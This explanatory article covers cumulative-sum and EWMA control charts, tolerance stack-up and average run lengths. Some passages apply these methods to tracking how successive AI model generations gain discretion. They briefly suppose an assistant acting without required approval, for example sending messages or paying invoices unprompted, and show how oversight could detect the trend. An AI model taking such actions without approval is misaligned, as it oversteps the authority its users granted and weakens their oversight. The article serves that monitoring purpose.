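# Detecting Small Persistent Shifts with Cumulative-Sum Monitoring and Tolerance Stack-Up, and Whether AI Discretion Can Have a Cumulative Budget

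## Why limits on single steps miss small lasting changes

Cumulative-sum monitoring and tolerance stack-up analysis are industrial engineering methods for handling small deviations that add up. Factories use cumulative-sum monitoring to detect, from a running record of measurements, when a process has shifted slightly and stayed there. Designers use stack-up analysis to calculate how far a finished assembly could be from its intended size when each part may be slightly off. The more familiar safeguard, a limit on each single measurement or change, can fail badly when the changes are small and keep coming.

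Suppose a process starts at 100 units, and its owner allows any adjustment that moves it by no more than 3 units from its previous setting. Ten adjustments of +1 would all pass, and the process would end at 110. The owner's rule is a per-step limit, which applies to one measurement or change at a time, without regard to earlier ones. All ten adjustments would still pass if the limit were halved to 1.5. If the owner instead compared each new setting with the original 100, the same limit of 3 would block the fourth adjustment.

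The process moved 10 units in total because the adjustments all went in the same direction and each was large enough to add up to a meaningful change when repeated. If the adjustments had alternated between +1 and −1, the process would have ended at 100. Ten upward adjustments of 0.1 would have moved it only to 101. Knowing that all the changes went in one direction is therefore not enough to tell how far the process has moved, and a series with several reversals can still produce a large total.

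### Noise and real change

The owner in this example knows every setting exactly, but real measurements scatter. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asked the reader to write the letter "a" repeatedly and try to make every copy the same. Nobody can, because the paper is rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are other causes that no one could list. Measurement noise is scatter of this kind, in which readings differ although the underlying process has stayed the same. Yet one person's letters can still be told apart from another's, so the scatter has a characteristic range, which a statistician can estimate.

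The usual measure of that range is the standard deviation, written σ. For example, the readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 have an average of 100 and differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of those differences are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 1.4. When noise follows the bell-shaped "normal" distribution, about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the average, 95% within two and 99.7% within three.

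A sustained shift is a lasting change in the average of a process, such as a move from 100 to 101 that doesn't reverse. A single reading of 103 doesn't count if later readings return to their usual scatter around 100. A false alarm is a signal of change when the process has not changed. A tighter limit catches more real changes but also more noise, so anyone who sets a limit has to trade false alarms against missed shifts.

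### Shewhart's control chart

The trade-off had practical consequences at Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System. Around 1920, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct its deviations can make the output more variable. If a reading is 2 units high by chance and the operator turns the machine down by 2, the machine is then set 2 units too low. Cancelling every deviation in full makes the output's standard deviation about 41% larger than leaving the machine alone. The company gave the problem to Walter Shewhart, a physicist, who devised the control chart in 1924.

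A control chart is a running plot of measurements with a rule for deciding when the process has changed. Its centre line marks the average of the baseline, meaning the measurements that define normal behaviour. Shewhart put a limit on each side:

upper limit = baseline average + 3σ

lower limit = baseline average − 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of whatever the chart plots, whether single readings, averages of several readings or percentages. When a point falls outside the limits, investigators look for what Shewhart called an assignable cause, one they can find and remove. They attribute variation inside the limits to chance causes, which are too many and too small to trace.

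Shewhart's inspection results for two kinds of apparatus over a year show that whether a bad month stands out depends on how much the results vary by chance. The worst month had 3.01% defective units for type A and 3.03% for type B, but only type A had points outside its limits. The standard deviation of a defective fraction p among n inspected units is √(p(1 − p)/n), so fewer inspections mean wider limits. Type A averaged 1.09% defective with about 483 inspections a month, which puts its upper limit near 2.5%. The two months that exceeded it were signals. Type B averaged 0.95% with only about 149 inspections a month, which puts its upper limit near 3.3%, so its worst month was plausible noise.

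*What are Control Charts?*, from NIST, the United States' national measurement institute, explains that with normally distributed noise, an unchanged process puts a point outside three-standard-deviation limits with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 points. Without the normal assumption, Chebyshev's theorem guarantees only that at least eight ninths of the points fall inside. Shewhart chose three from experience rather than deriving it from either result. He argued that the limits should balance the cost of looking for trouble that does not exist against the cost of overlooking trouble that does, and reported that three was an acceptable compromise.

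Shewhart's first evidence came from factory production of about thirty telephone items made in very large numbers. Engineers traced and removed the causes behind out-of-limit points, and the average defective fraction fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. Shewhart conceded that this showed only that points outside the limits had findable causes, not that points inside had none. For that he turned to a study of electrical insulation, in which researchers removed several causes, saw all later points fall inside the limits, and then searched considerably further without finding another cause. That is decent support for leaving ordinary scatter alone, but weak evidence that a small lasting shift would show up.

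### What happens when each point stands alone

The basic Shewhart rule uses only the latest point, which is a strength when faults are large and sudden. *Uses of Shewhart Charts*, a page by the statistical software company SAS, describes the typical special cause (a later name for an assignable cause) as a local, sporadic problem such as a machine failure or a mistakenly recorded measurement. If a failure moves the average by five standard deviations, the new average lies two standard deviations beyond the limit, and about 98% of readings will raise an alarm. Including earlier normal readings would only dilute the signal. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* notes that a chart that pools past data can be slower to catch a large shift.

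Limits on single readings are slow to detect small shifts. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above it. Noise carries a reading over that limit about 2.3% of the time, so the first alarm takes 1/0.023, or about 44, readings on average. *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, from the statistical software maker JMP, gives the same figure and illustrates it with simulated colour measurements of printed book covers. The average rises by one standard deviation after the thirty-fifth reading, and none of the next 35 readings crosses a limit. A run of that length without an alarm has a probability of about 45%. The rule tests each reading separately, so even forty slightly high readings in a row raise no alarm if each is within the limits.

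The problem also appears in real records. A calibration laboratory regularly weighs a check standard, an object whose mass it knows well, to find out whether its weighing has changed. NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* charts measurements of a kilogram check standard against limits based on data from before 1985. The later measurements shifted by a small but significant amount. Only a few fell outside the limits, and the shift was apparent on that chart only to someone looking at the whole plot.

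Averaging is one way to make the chart more sensitive. Averages of four readings have half the standard deviation of single readings, so their limits are half as far from the centre line. A shift of one standard deviation in the single readings then takes about six averages to detect, or some 25 readings instead of 44. But a group that spans a change mixes readings from before and after it, so Shewhart wanted groups to be as small as possible. The test could still be weak with small groups. He cited a calculation by his colleague F. W. Winters that, with samples of four, it would detect a difference of one standard deviation between two groups only 4% of the time.

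By 1941, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Shewhart was also advising users to treat seven or more consecutive points on one side of the centre line as a possible shift. In an unchanged process, any given seven consecutive points all fall above the line with probability 1/128. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the probability is about 30%. The rule ignores how far each point falls from the line, so it gives hardly any information about the size of a shift. JMP reports that adding a standard set of such tests cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 44 readings to 10, but greatly raises the false-alarm rate.

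### When the reference moves too

The owner missed the ten adjustments at the start for a different reason. Each setting became the reference for the next, and better statistics would not have fixed that. A Shewhart chart with its centre line fixed at 100 and a standard deviation of 1 unit would almost certainly have caught the movement, since readings around 110 are far above its upper limit of 103.

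The American kilogram is an example of this second failure. The US national standard of mass was a platinum-iridium cylinder, K20, which was checked against a similar cylinder, K4. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) reports that NIST sent both to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris for recalibration, about a decade after the previous visit. K20 appeared to have gained 0.045 milligrams and K4 0.053 milligrams, unprecedented changes for either cylinder over so short a time. NIST's own comparisons had not revealed these changes, because two cylinders that change by nearly the same amount still agree with each other. Whenever NIST had weighed K4 against K20, K4 had been within 0.004 milligrams of its expected value.

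The kilogram was then defined as the mass of one object, the international prototype, but the BIPM seldom took it out. BIPM's *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg* explains that the bureau had maintained the unit on ten working standards since 1992. When it compared them with the prototype in 2014, it found that they had lost mass and that the unit it maintained was off by 0.035 milligrams. An object seems heavier when weighed against a standard that has become lighter, so much of the American cylinders' apparent gain was probably a loss in the reference. Comparing the copies with one another could not show which had changed, so someone had to compare them with the prototype.

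### Two methods for two questions

Engineers use two broad methods, at different times, to deal with small changes that accumulate. A cumulative-sum chart adds up deviations from a target over successive measurements, which helps them decide whether the process has moved. It needs a record, and it can find a shift that nobody intended or approved. A stack-up analysis needs no record of movement. It uses the tolerances, the deviations permitted for each part or step, to calculate how large the total deviation could be. For the process at the start of this section, ten permitted steps of up to 3 units could move it 30 units in the worst case, and the owner could have known that before making any adjustment. The process actually moved 10 units, and neither figure can substitute for the other.

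### The same problem with successive AI models

AI developers release models, the trained programs behind chatbots and software agents, in quick succession. Each new model, or generation, is usually compared with the one before it. It may also have slightly more discretion than the last, where discretion means the range of actions an AI system takes without a person's approval. Discretion can grow because a developer or user removes a step at which the system had to ask, or because the system goes ahead where it should have asked.

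The first version of an office assistant might draft replies for a person to send. The next version might send routine replies itself, a later one might also decline meetings, and the one after that might also pay small invoices. A reviewer who compares each version only with its predecessor sees a modest extension every time, much as the owner of the process saw ten adjustments of 1 unit. Comparing the latest version with the first shows that the assistant has gone from drafting replies to spending money.

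Two models with identical permissions may use them differently if their dispositions differ. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as declining access it does not need. Dispositions can change between generations while the written permissions stay the same, so a list of what each generation may do would miss some of the discretion that models take. A model with wide permissions may also seldom use them, so a behavioural test might miss authority that it holds but has not yet used.

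A cumulative budget would limit total change from a fixed starting point, in addition to any limits on single releases. Enforcing one for discretion would first require a way to measure it. Mass had an agreed unit and an original object in a vault, and drift still caused trouble. For discretion, someone would have to choose the tasks, decide what counts as acting without approval, and keep the test comparable across models released years apart. A model's behaviour also varies between trials, so a small difference between two generations may be noise. Even a consistent direction would not by itself mean that the budget was running out, because successive models might all become slightly bolder by amounts that never matter. A series of models whose changes reversed direction several times could still end up far from where it began.

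## How a cumulative-sum chart works

Forty slightly high readings in a row are strong evidence of a shift, but Shewhart's basic rule does not combine that evidence. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for detecting changes as data arrive, calls this the Shewhart chart's "information loss". In 1954, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published a remedy in *Biometrika*, the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. It subtracts a fixed allowance from each reading's deviation from a target, keeps a running sum of the results, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

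Page built the chart from a test that the statistician Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that the average is 100 and that it is 101. After each reading the tester updates a score, which goes up if the reading fits 101 better and down if it fits 100 better. The tester accepts 101 if the score reaches an upper limit, accepts 100 if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

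That works for a batch of goods, which doesn't change while the inspector samples it. A process can change later, so a verdict of "no change" can't be final. Page proposed restarting the test whenever it ended in "no change" and stopping only when it ended in "change". *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, illustrates this with a simulated series in which the test ends in "no change" at readings 5, 12 and 24 and raises the alarm at reading 30. Page also suggested, on intuition, setting the lower limit at zero, which later mathematicians proved was the best choice.

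### The two sums

The chart is easiest to use with standardised readings. If x is a reading, its standardised value is

z = (x − baseline average) / σ

With a baseline average of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 103 becomes z = 1.5. The user then keeps two sums, both starting at zero:

upper sum: C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

lower sum: D = max(0, previous D − z − k)

The upper sum responds to a rise in the average and the lower sum to a fall. The chart raises an alarm when either one exceeds the threshold h. The allowance k is subtracted from each deviation, and "max(0, …)" resets a sum to zero whenever it would go negative.

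The allowance is needed because a plain total of the z values wanders away from zero even when the process hasn't changed. The total of n independent readings has a standard deviation of √n, so after 100 readings it is often 10 or more away from zero. With 0.5 subtracted from every reading, each one contributes −0.5 on average to the upper sum while the process is unchanged, and +0.5 if the process average rises by one standard deviation.

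The reset keeps the allowance from pulling the sum far below zero during a long quiet period. Without the reset, the sum would be about −500 after 1,000 quiet readings, and a later shift would have to make up all of that before it could raise an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, explains that a negative sum only means that recent data look normal, so the chart can discard it and restart from zero.

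### A worked series

The table applies both sums to nineteen standardised readings, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Reading | z | z − k | Upper sum C | Lower sum D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.3 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
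| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 14 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 17 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |

The largest reading is 1.8, well below Shewhart's limit of 3, yet the upper sum exceeds 5 at reading 19. The sum is exactly 5.0 at reading 18, so the rule in *Change Detection Algorithms*, which raises the alarm at "h or more", would raise it one reading sooner. Without the reset, the sum would have fallen to −5.1 by reading 10 and risen only to 0.2 by reading 19.

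Shewhart's extra rule about seven consecutive points on one side of the centre line would have flagged this series at reading 17, but one reading just below the line would have restarted the count. Such a reading only slightly reduces the cumulative sum.

The chart also gives an estimate of when the shift began. The upper sum was last at zero at reading 10, so the best guess is that the average rose between readings 10 and 11. The size of the shift follows from the nine readings since then:

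estimated shift = k + C/9 = 0.5 + 5.3/9 ≈ 1.09

The estimated shift is the average of readings 11 to 19, because C is their total minus nine allowances. If the process had stayed at its new level, the sum would have kept growing past 5.3 while the estimated shift stayed near 1, so the sum doesn't measure the size of the shift.

The chart's estimate of when a shift began can be accurate even when the alarm is late. In *The CUSUM algorithm*, Granjon (2014) simulated a series whose average rose by one standard deviation at reading 1,000, and used a very high alarm threshold of 100. The alarm came 201 readings after the change, but the estimated starting point was off by only one reading.

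The chart's estimates of when a shift began and how large it is can also be poor. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a textbook by Lawson, works through fifteen simulated readings with k = 0.5 and h = 5, in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after reading 7. The alarm comes at reading 12, with no reading outside Shewhart's limits. However, a few high early readings lifted the sum off zero at reading 2, and it did not return to zero before the alarm. The last zero therefore dates the change six readings too early, and the estimated shift is only 1.04 standard deviations because it averages in readings from before the change. The estimated shift after an alarm is also always larger than k, even if the alarm is false.

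### Where the formula comes from

The allowance is usually half the shift that the user wants to catch. This follows from comparing two bell curves, one centred on 0 for the unchanged process and one centred on δ for the shifted process, both with a standard deviation of 1. The height of each curve at z, written f₀ for the unchanged process and f₁ for the shifted one, measures how readily that process produces readings near z. The heights are proportional to exp(−z²/2) and exp(−(z − δ)²/2). Their ratio f₁/f₀, the likelihood ratio, shows how strongly a reading favours the shift, and its logarithm is

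ln(f₁/f₀) = z²/2 − (z − δ)²/2 = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

For independent readings, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing every term and the threshold by δ does not change when the alarm comes. Each term becomes z − δ/2, which is the chart's z − k with k = δ/2.

The allowance is therefore the midpoint between the old average and the new one, where the two curves cross. For example, reading 13 in the table is 0.4, which is above the target but closer to 0 than to 1, so it counts slightly against a shift of one standard deviation and lowers the sum by 0.1.

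The tester still doesn't know when the shift began, but can try every possible starting point, add up the scores from there to the latest reading, and keep the largest total. This doesn't require a new search at each reading. The tester adds the new score, z − k, to the previous largest total and replaces any negative result with zero, the total when no readings are counted. This gives the recursion C = max(0, previous C + z − k), where C is the largest total.

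Granjon gives an equivalent form without a reset, in which C is the running total of z − k minus the lowest value that total has reached. In the worked series, the running total reaches its lowest value, −5.1, at reading 10 and is 0.2 at reading 19, so C at reading 19 is 0.2 − (−5.1) = 5.3.

With δ = 1, a sum of 5.3 means that readings 11 to 19 are about 200 times (e^5.3) as likely under a shift of one standard deviation as under no shift. The method chose the starting point that makes this ratio as large as possible, and the ratio doesn't account for how rare shifts are, so it doesn't give the odds that the process has changed.

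The user also has to choose δ before the data arrive. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three reasonable options: the smallest shift that could occur, the likeliest shift, and the shift that would do the most harm if missed. The chart has the shortest average detection delay for a given false-alarm rate only when the actual shift is of size δ. Bourazas points out that Shewhart's upper limit is the special case k = 3 and h = 0. By the same halving rule, Shewhart's limit is best suited to a shift of six standard deviations, which helps explain why it is slow to detect small ones.

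The derivation doesn't depend on bell curves. If the user knows the distribution of readings before and after a change, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio can replace z − k in the recursion. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They measured how uncertain the model was about its final answer at each step, and found that the uncertainty tends to drop abruptly, after which answers are much more often right and further reasoning adds little. They then used a cumulative sum to detect the drop and stop the model. Average accuracy was 63.06% with 11.1% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models generate), against 59.78% for the better of two rival stopping methods. The change was desirable in this case, and the aim was to detect it early without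 stopping a model that was still uncertain of its answer.

### The V-mask

Users of early charts often plotted the plain total of z, with no allowance or reset. A shift appears on such a plot as a change of slope, which is easy to see. The V-mask, a V-shaped template that George Barnard introduced in 1959, gave them a rule for deciding when the slope had changed.

SAS's *Defining the V-Mask for a Two-Sided Cusum Scheme* places the origin of a V-shaped mask on the latest point, with the V opening backwards over the earlier ones. The arms start a distance h above and below the latest point, and each arm moves outward by k for each reading further back. An earlier point below the lower arm signals an upward shift, and one above the upper arm signals a downward shift.

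In the worked series the plain total is −0.1 at reading 10 and 9.7 at reading 19. With the mask on reading 19, the height of the lower arm at reading 10, nine readings back, is

9.7 − 5 − 9 × 0.5 = 0.2

The total at reading 10 is below that, so the mask raises an alarm. No other earlier point is below the arm. If the mask is placed on reading 18 instead, the arm passes through the point for reading 10, which matches the upper sum of exactly 5.0 at reading 18.

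This match occurs because the two-sided mask is the same test as the two sums C and D. The vertical gap between the latest total and an earlier one, minus k for each reading in between, is the sum of z − k over those readings. C is the largest of these sums, so some earlier point lies below the arm exactly when C exceeds h. *Control charts*, an international standard, still covers both forms.

Some users set the mask by choosing two error rates, as in Wald's original test, and calculating h from them. SAS warns that the actual rates may be quite different, because the mask has no region in which the user accepts "no change" and stops. It advises checking the average run length instead, which is the average number of readings before an alarm.

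### Counts and yes-or-no results

Many inspections produce a number of faults or a pass-or-fail result rather than a measurement. The chart then adds up counts, and the likelihood ratio again supplies the allowance. For counts of scattered events that follow the Poisson distribution, with an acceptable average a and an unacceptable average b,

k = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

and the upper sum is C = max(0, previous C + count − k).

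Lawson's chapter applies this to a Motorola factory that tested the fine gold wires in its sensors by pulling them until they broke. Inspectors pulled 16 wires per sample and counted the breaks at a spot that indicated too much welding energy. An average of 1.88 such breaks per sample was acceptable and 3.2 was not, which gives k = 2.48. The inspectors used k = 2 so that they could do the sums in their heads, and they set h at 10.

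The first ten counts were 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 5, 4, 5 and 5, and the cumulative sum went 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1, 4, 6, 9, 12. The cumulative-sum chart raised an alarm at sample 10, while a Shewhart chart of the same counts, with its upper limit at 5.99, didn't signal until sample 14. Rounding the allowance k down to 2 makes false alarms more likely, because 2 is barely above the acceptable average and the sum therefore tends to fall only slowly when the process is running acceptably.

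Cumulative sums can also detect a fall in the rate of a rare event. If the average count is 2, a Shewhart chart's lower limit is below zero, so no count can cross it. A lower cumulative sum, which tracks decreases, still builds up if zeros and ones become more common.

For yes-or-no results, suppose that the baseline rate is p and that the user wants to catch a rise to q. In batches of m trials, the allowance per batch that Bourazas gives is equivalent to

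k = m × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] / ln[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

This form suits most tests of AI behaviour, in which a model either does something or doesn't. Suppose an office assistant sends messages without the required approval in 5% of test tasks, and its developer wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. A violation is twice as likely at the higher rate, while a task without one is about 5% less likely, so it takes about thirteen clean tasks to cancel the evidence from one violation.

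With batches of 100 tasks, the formula gives k = 7.24. Suppose successive batches contain 5, 4, 6, 5, 9, 11, 8 and 10 violations. The upper sum stays at zero for the first four batches, then rises to 1.76, 5.52, 6.28 and 9.04. With a threshold of 7, the eighth batch triggers the alarm. The sum was last zero at the fourth batch, so the chart places the change after that batch. The upper limit on a Shewhart chart for a 5% rate would be 11.5 violations, which no batch reaches.

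Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) built a related chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* for a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a vehicle rather than an animal. Such a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the pictures it rates at 70% really show vehicles. The chart adds up evidence that the model's probabilities no longer match the outcomes. It requires only the predictions and the true answers, so outside testers could run it without access to the model's internals.

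Franck and colleagues also note that machine-learning specialists call the same statistic the Page-Hinkley test and usually choose the baseline differently. Quality engineers compare readings with a target or with an average from a preliminary period, while machine-learning users mostly compare them with the average of all readings so far, including the latest. After a shift, that average moves towards the new level and so hides part of the change, as with the American kilogram. In Granjon's simulation, re-estimating the average and the standard deviation from all the data lengthened the wait for an alarm from 201 readings to 278.

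### Shifts smaller than the allowance

If the average rises by less than k, the upper sum still tends to fall. With k = 0.5 and a lasting shift of 0.25, each reading changes the sum by −0.25 on average, so evidence of the shift never builds up steadily. Noise sometimes carries the sum over the threshold anyway, and this happens more often than in an unchanged process. For h = 5, SAS gives an average wait for an alarm of about 142 readings with an upward shift of 0.25, against 931 with no shift. But these alarms depend on chance, and might never come if the noise were very small.

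Whether this matters depends on what the readings measure. If each one measures the level of the process against a fixed baseline, a shift that stays at 0.25 may be harmless, and the allowance is meant to ignore it. If the process instead rises by 0.4 at every step, its levels, ignoring noise, are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. The upper sum is then 0, 0.3, 1.0, 2.1, 3.6 and 5.5, and the alarm comes at the sixth step.

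Now suppose the chart tracks the size of each step instead of the level. Every entry is 0.4, which is less than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. After 100 steps, the process has moved 40 standard deviations without an alarm. A developer that charts only the difference between each AI model and its predecessor could miss a steady trend in the same way.

Making k smaller helps the chart detect small shifts sooner, but it causes more false alarms or slower detection of larger shifts. In SAS's tables, halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 with h fixed at 4 cuts the average wait to detect a shift of 0.25 standard deviations from 77 readings to 27. It also cuts the average time between false alarms from 335 readings to 77. Raising h to 8 increases that time to 737 readings, but the chart then takes slightly longer than the original chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) to detect shifts of one standard deviation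 or more.

A smaller allowance doesn't remove the blind spot either, since steps smaller than the new k can still go unnoticed. Setting k to zero would remove it, but then only the reset would hold the sum down. With h = 5, an unchanged process would raise a false alarm about every 38 readings. Restoring the original interval of 931 readings would require a threshold of about 29, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives. A shift of one standard deviation would then take about 30 readings to detect instead of 10.

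The other solution is to keep the allowance and add a separate limit on the total distance from the starting point. With a limit of 3, steps of 0.4 would trigger it at the eighth step, when the total reaches 3.2, however slowly those steps came. Unlike the cumulative-sum chart, this limit requires someone to decide how much total change is acceptable. The original also has to remain available for comparison. If the total comes from adding up separately measured steps, their errors accumulate too. If 25 steps each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 5. Measuring the latest level directly against the original avoids that build-up.

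## How soon the charts raise an alarm, and when they fail

The values of k and h determine how often a cumulative-sum chart raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real shift. Engineers express both as an average run length (ARL), the average number of readings before an alarm. The ARL should be long when there is no shift, because every alarm is then false, and short when there is one, because it is then the average delay in detecting the shift. This delay depends on the size of the shift, so a chart has a different ARL for each size.

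A single run can be much shorter or longer than the average. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, found that in a close relative of the cumulative-sum chart, a false alarm is about equally likely at any reading after the first few. With an ARL of 465, the chance of a false alarm within 100 readings is therefore about 19%, and half of all runs end by about reading 322.

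The ARL is also measured in readings, not time. Ten readings take ten minutes on a machine measured every minute, but could take years for a developer that gets one reading per released AI model.

### Siegmund's approximation

A Shewhart chart tests each reading separately, so its ARL is one divided by the probability that a reading falls outside the limits. Successive cumulative sums depend on one another, so the same division doesn't work for them. In 1985 the statistician David Siegmund published an approximation, which Bourazas gives for the upper sum in an unchanged process:

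ARL ≈ [exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

The 1.166 is a correction for the fact that the sum moves in jumps and so tends to overshoot its boundaries. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, both b and 2kb are 6.166, and

ARL ≈ (476.3 − 6.2 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 938

The exact figure in SAS's tables is 931. A two-sided chart also has a lower sum that can raise false alarms, and the two rates add:

1/ARL = 1/(upper ARL) + 1/(lower ARL)

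This halves the interval to about 469 readings, against an exact figure of 465.

The same formula gives the delay after an upward shift of δ standard deviations if k − δ replaces k. For a shift of one standard deviation, k − δ is −0.5 and

ARL ≈ (0.002 + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 10.3

The exact delay is 10.4. When the shift equals the allowance, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, give b² for that case. For a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives 38.0 readings, which matches the exact figure to one decimal place.

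Chen and colleagues also simulated a chart that combines several measurements into one sum and raises a false alarm about once every 200 readings. For a shift of one standard deviation, the formula predicted an average delay of 7.34 readings and the simulation gave 7.31. Individual delays had a standard deviation of about 4 readings.

Because of the exponential in the formula, a small increase in the threshold h makes false alarms much rarer. In SAS's tables, with k = 0.5, raising h from 4 to 5 to 6 lengthens the upper sum's average time between false alarms from 335 to 931 to 2,553 readings. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4 readings. After such a shift the sum gains half a unit per reading on average, so each extra unit of threshold adds two readings to the delay.

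Exact values require a computer. Lucas and Saccucci divided the range between their chart's limits into as many as 83 slices. They calculated the probability that the next reading would move the plotted value from each slice to every other, then used these probabilities to find the average number of readings before the value left the range.

### Comparison with Shewhart's chart

The table shows ARLs that *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates for two-sided charts of single readings. The Shewhart chart has limits at three standard deviations, and both cumulative-sum charts use k = 0.5 and h = 5. The next subsections explain the head start and the moving average.

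| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with head start | Moving average (λ = 0.2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 370.4 | 465.4 | 430.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The ordinary cumulative-sum chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and it raises fewer false alarms. Its speed advantage disappears for large shifts. In the finer table in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, the cumulative-sum chart is still slightly faster at 2.5 standard deviations (3.11 readings against 3.24) but slower at 3.

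Shewhart's chart is faster there because one reading is enough to trigger it. A sum that starts at zero raises an alarm on the first reading only if that reading is above h + k, or 5.5 standard deviations, while Shewhart's limit is at 3. After a shift of 5 standard deviations, the first reading exceeds 5.5 about 31% of the time and exceeds 3 about 98% of the time. Where the cumulative-sum chart is slower in the table, the difference is always less than one reading, whereas it is 117 readings faster for a shift of half a standard deviation. But one extra reading may be expensive if it means another batch of ruined goods.

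The table assumes that the shift is present from the first reading, when the sums are at zero. If the process has been running normally, noise will often have raised the relevant sum above zero before the shift begins. Lucas and Saccucci give an average delay of 9.6 readings for a shift of one standard deviation in that case, compared with 10.4 when the sums start at zero.

### Moving averages

S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959. It replaces the running sum with a running average that gradually forgets old readings:

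new average = λ × latest reading + (1 − λ) × previous average

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest reading counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. The average usually starts at the target, and the chart raises an alarm when it moves outside

target ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

where L sets the width of the limits. The chart in the table has L = 2.938, which places the limits 0.98 standard deviations from the target. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so these limits can be far narrower than Shewhart's. With λ = 1 the average is just the latest reading, and the chart is Shewhart's.

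A small λ makes the chart detect small shifts sooner and large shifts later. For charts with about 500 readings between false alarms, Lucas and Saccucci found that the best λ was about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one and roughly 0.7 for three. A chart with λ = 0.05 takes 28.8 readings to detect the smallest shift and 3.5 to detect the largest. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 88.8 and 1.9.

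Lucas and Saccucci saw little practical difference between well-chosen EWMA and cumulative-sum charts, and advised users to keep whichever they already had. An EWMA is convenient because its plotted value, unlike a cumulative sum, estimates the current level of the process. But it can respond slowly if the average is on the opposite side from the shift when the shift begins. For example, if noise has pulled the average down to its lower limit just before an upward shift, the new readings must first offset the earlier low ones.

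For an EWMA designed to catch a shift of one standard deviation (λ = 0.133), Lucas and Saccucci calculated an average delay of 13.3 readings from that starting point, compared with 10.1 from the target. When the EWMA is at its worst point, a single reading would have to be about 10.7 standard deviations above the target to raise an alarm at once. The upper cumulative sum can't get into this position, because the reset stops it from going below zero. Lucas and Saccucci thought such a start highly unlikely, and suggested adding a limit on single readings for users who want to guard against it.

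### Head starts, run rules and combined charts

Processes often go wrong at start-up, or continue to run badly after a repair that didn't work. James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested in 1982 that users start both sums at h/2 instead of zero. If the process is off target, the sum then has only half as far to rise to reach h. If it is on target, a start of 2.5 disappears after about five readings, since the sum loses half a unit per reading on average. In the table, this fast initial response cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but also shortens the time between false alarms from 465 readings to 430. It speeds up detection only for shifts present at or soon after the start.

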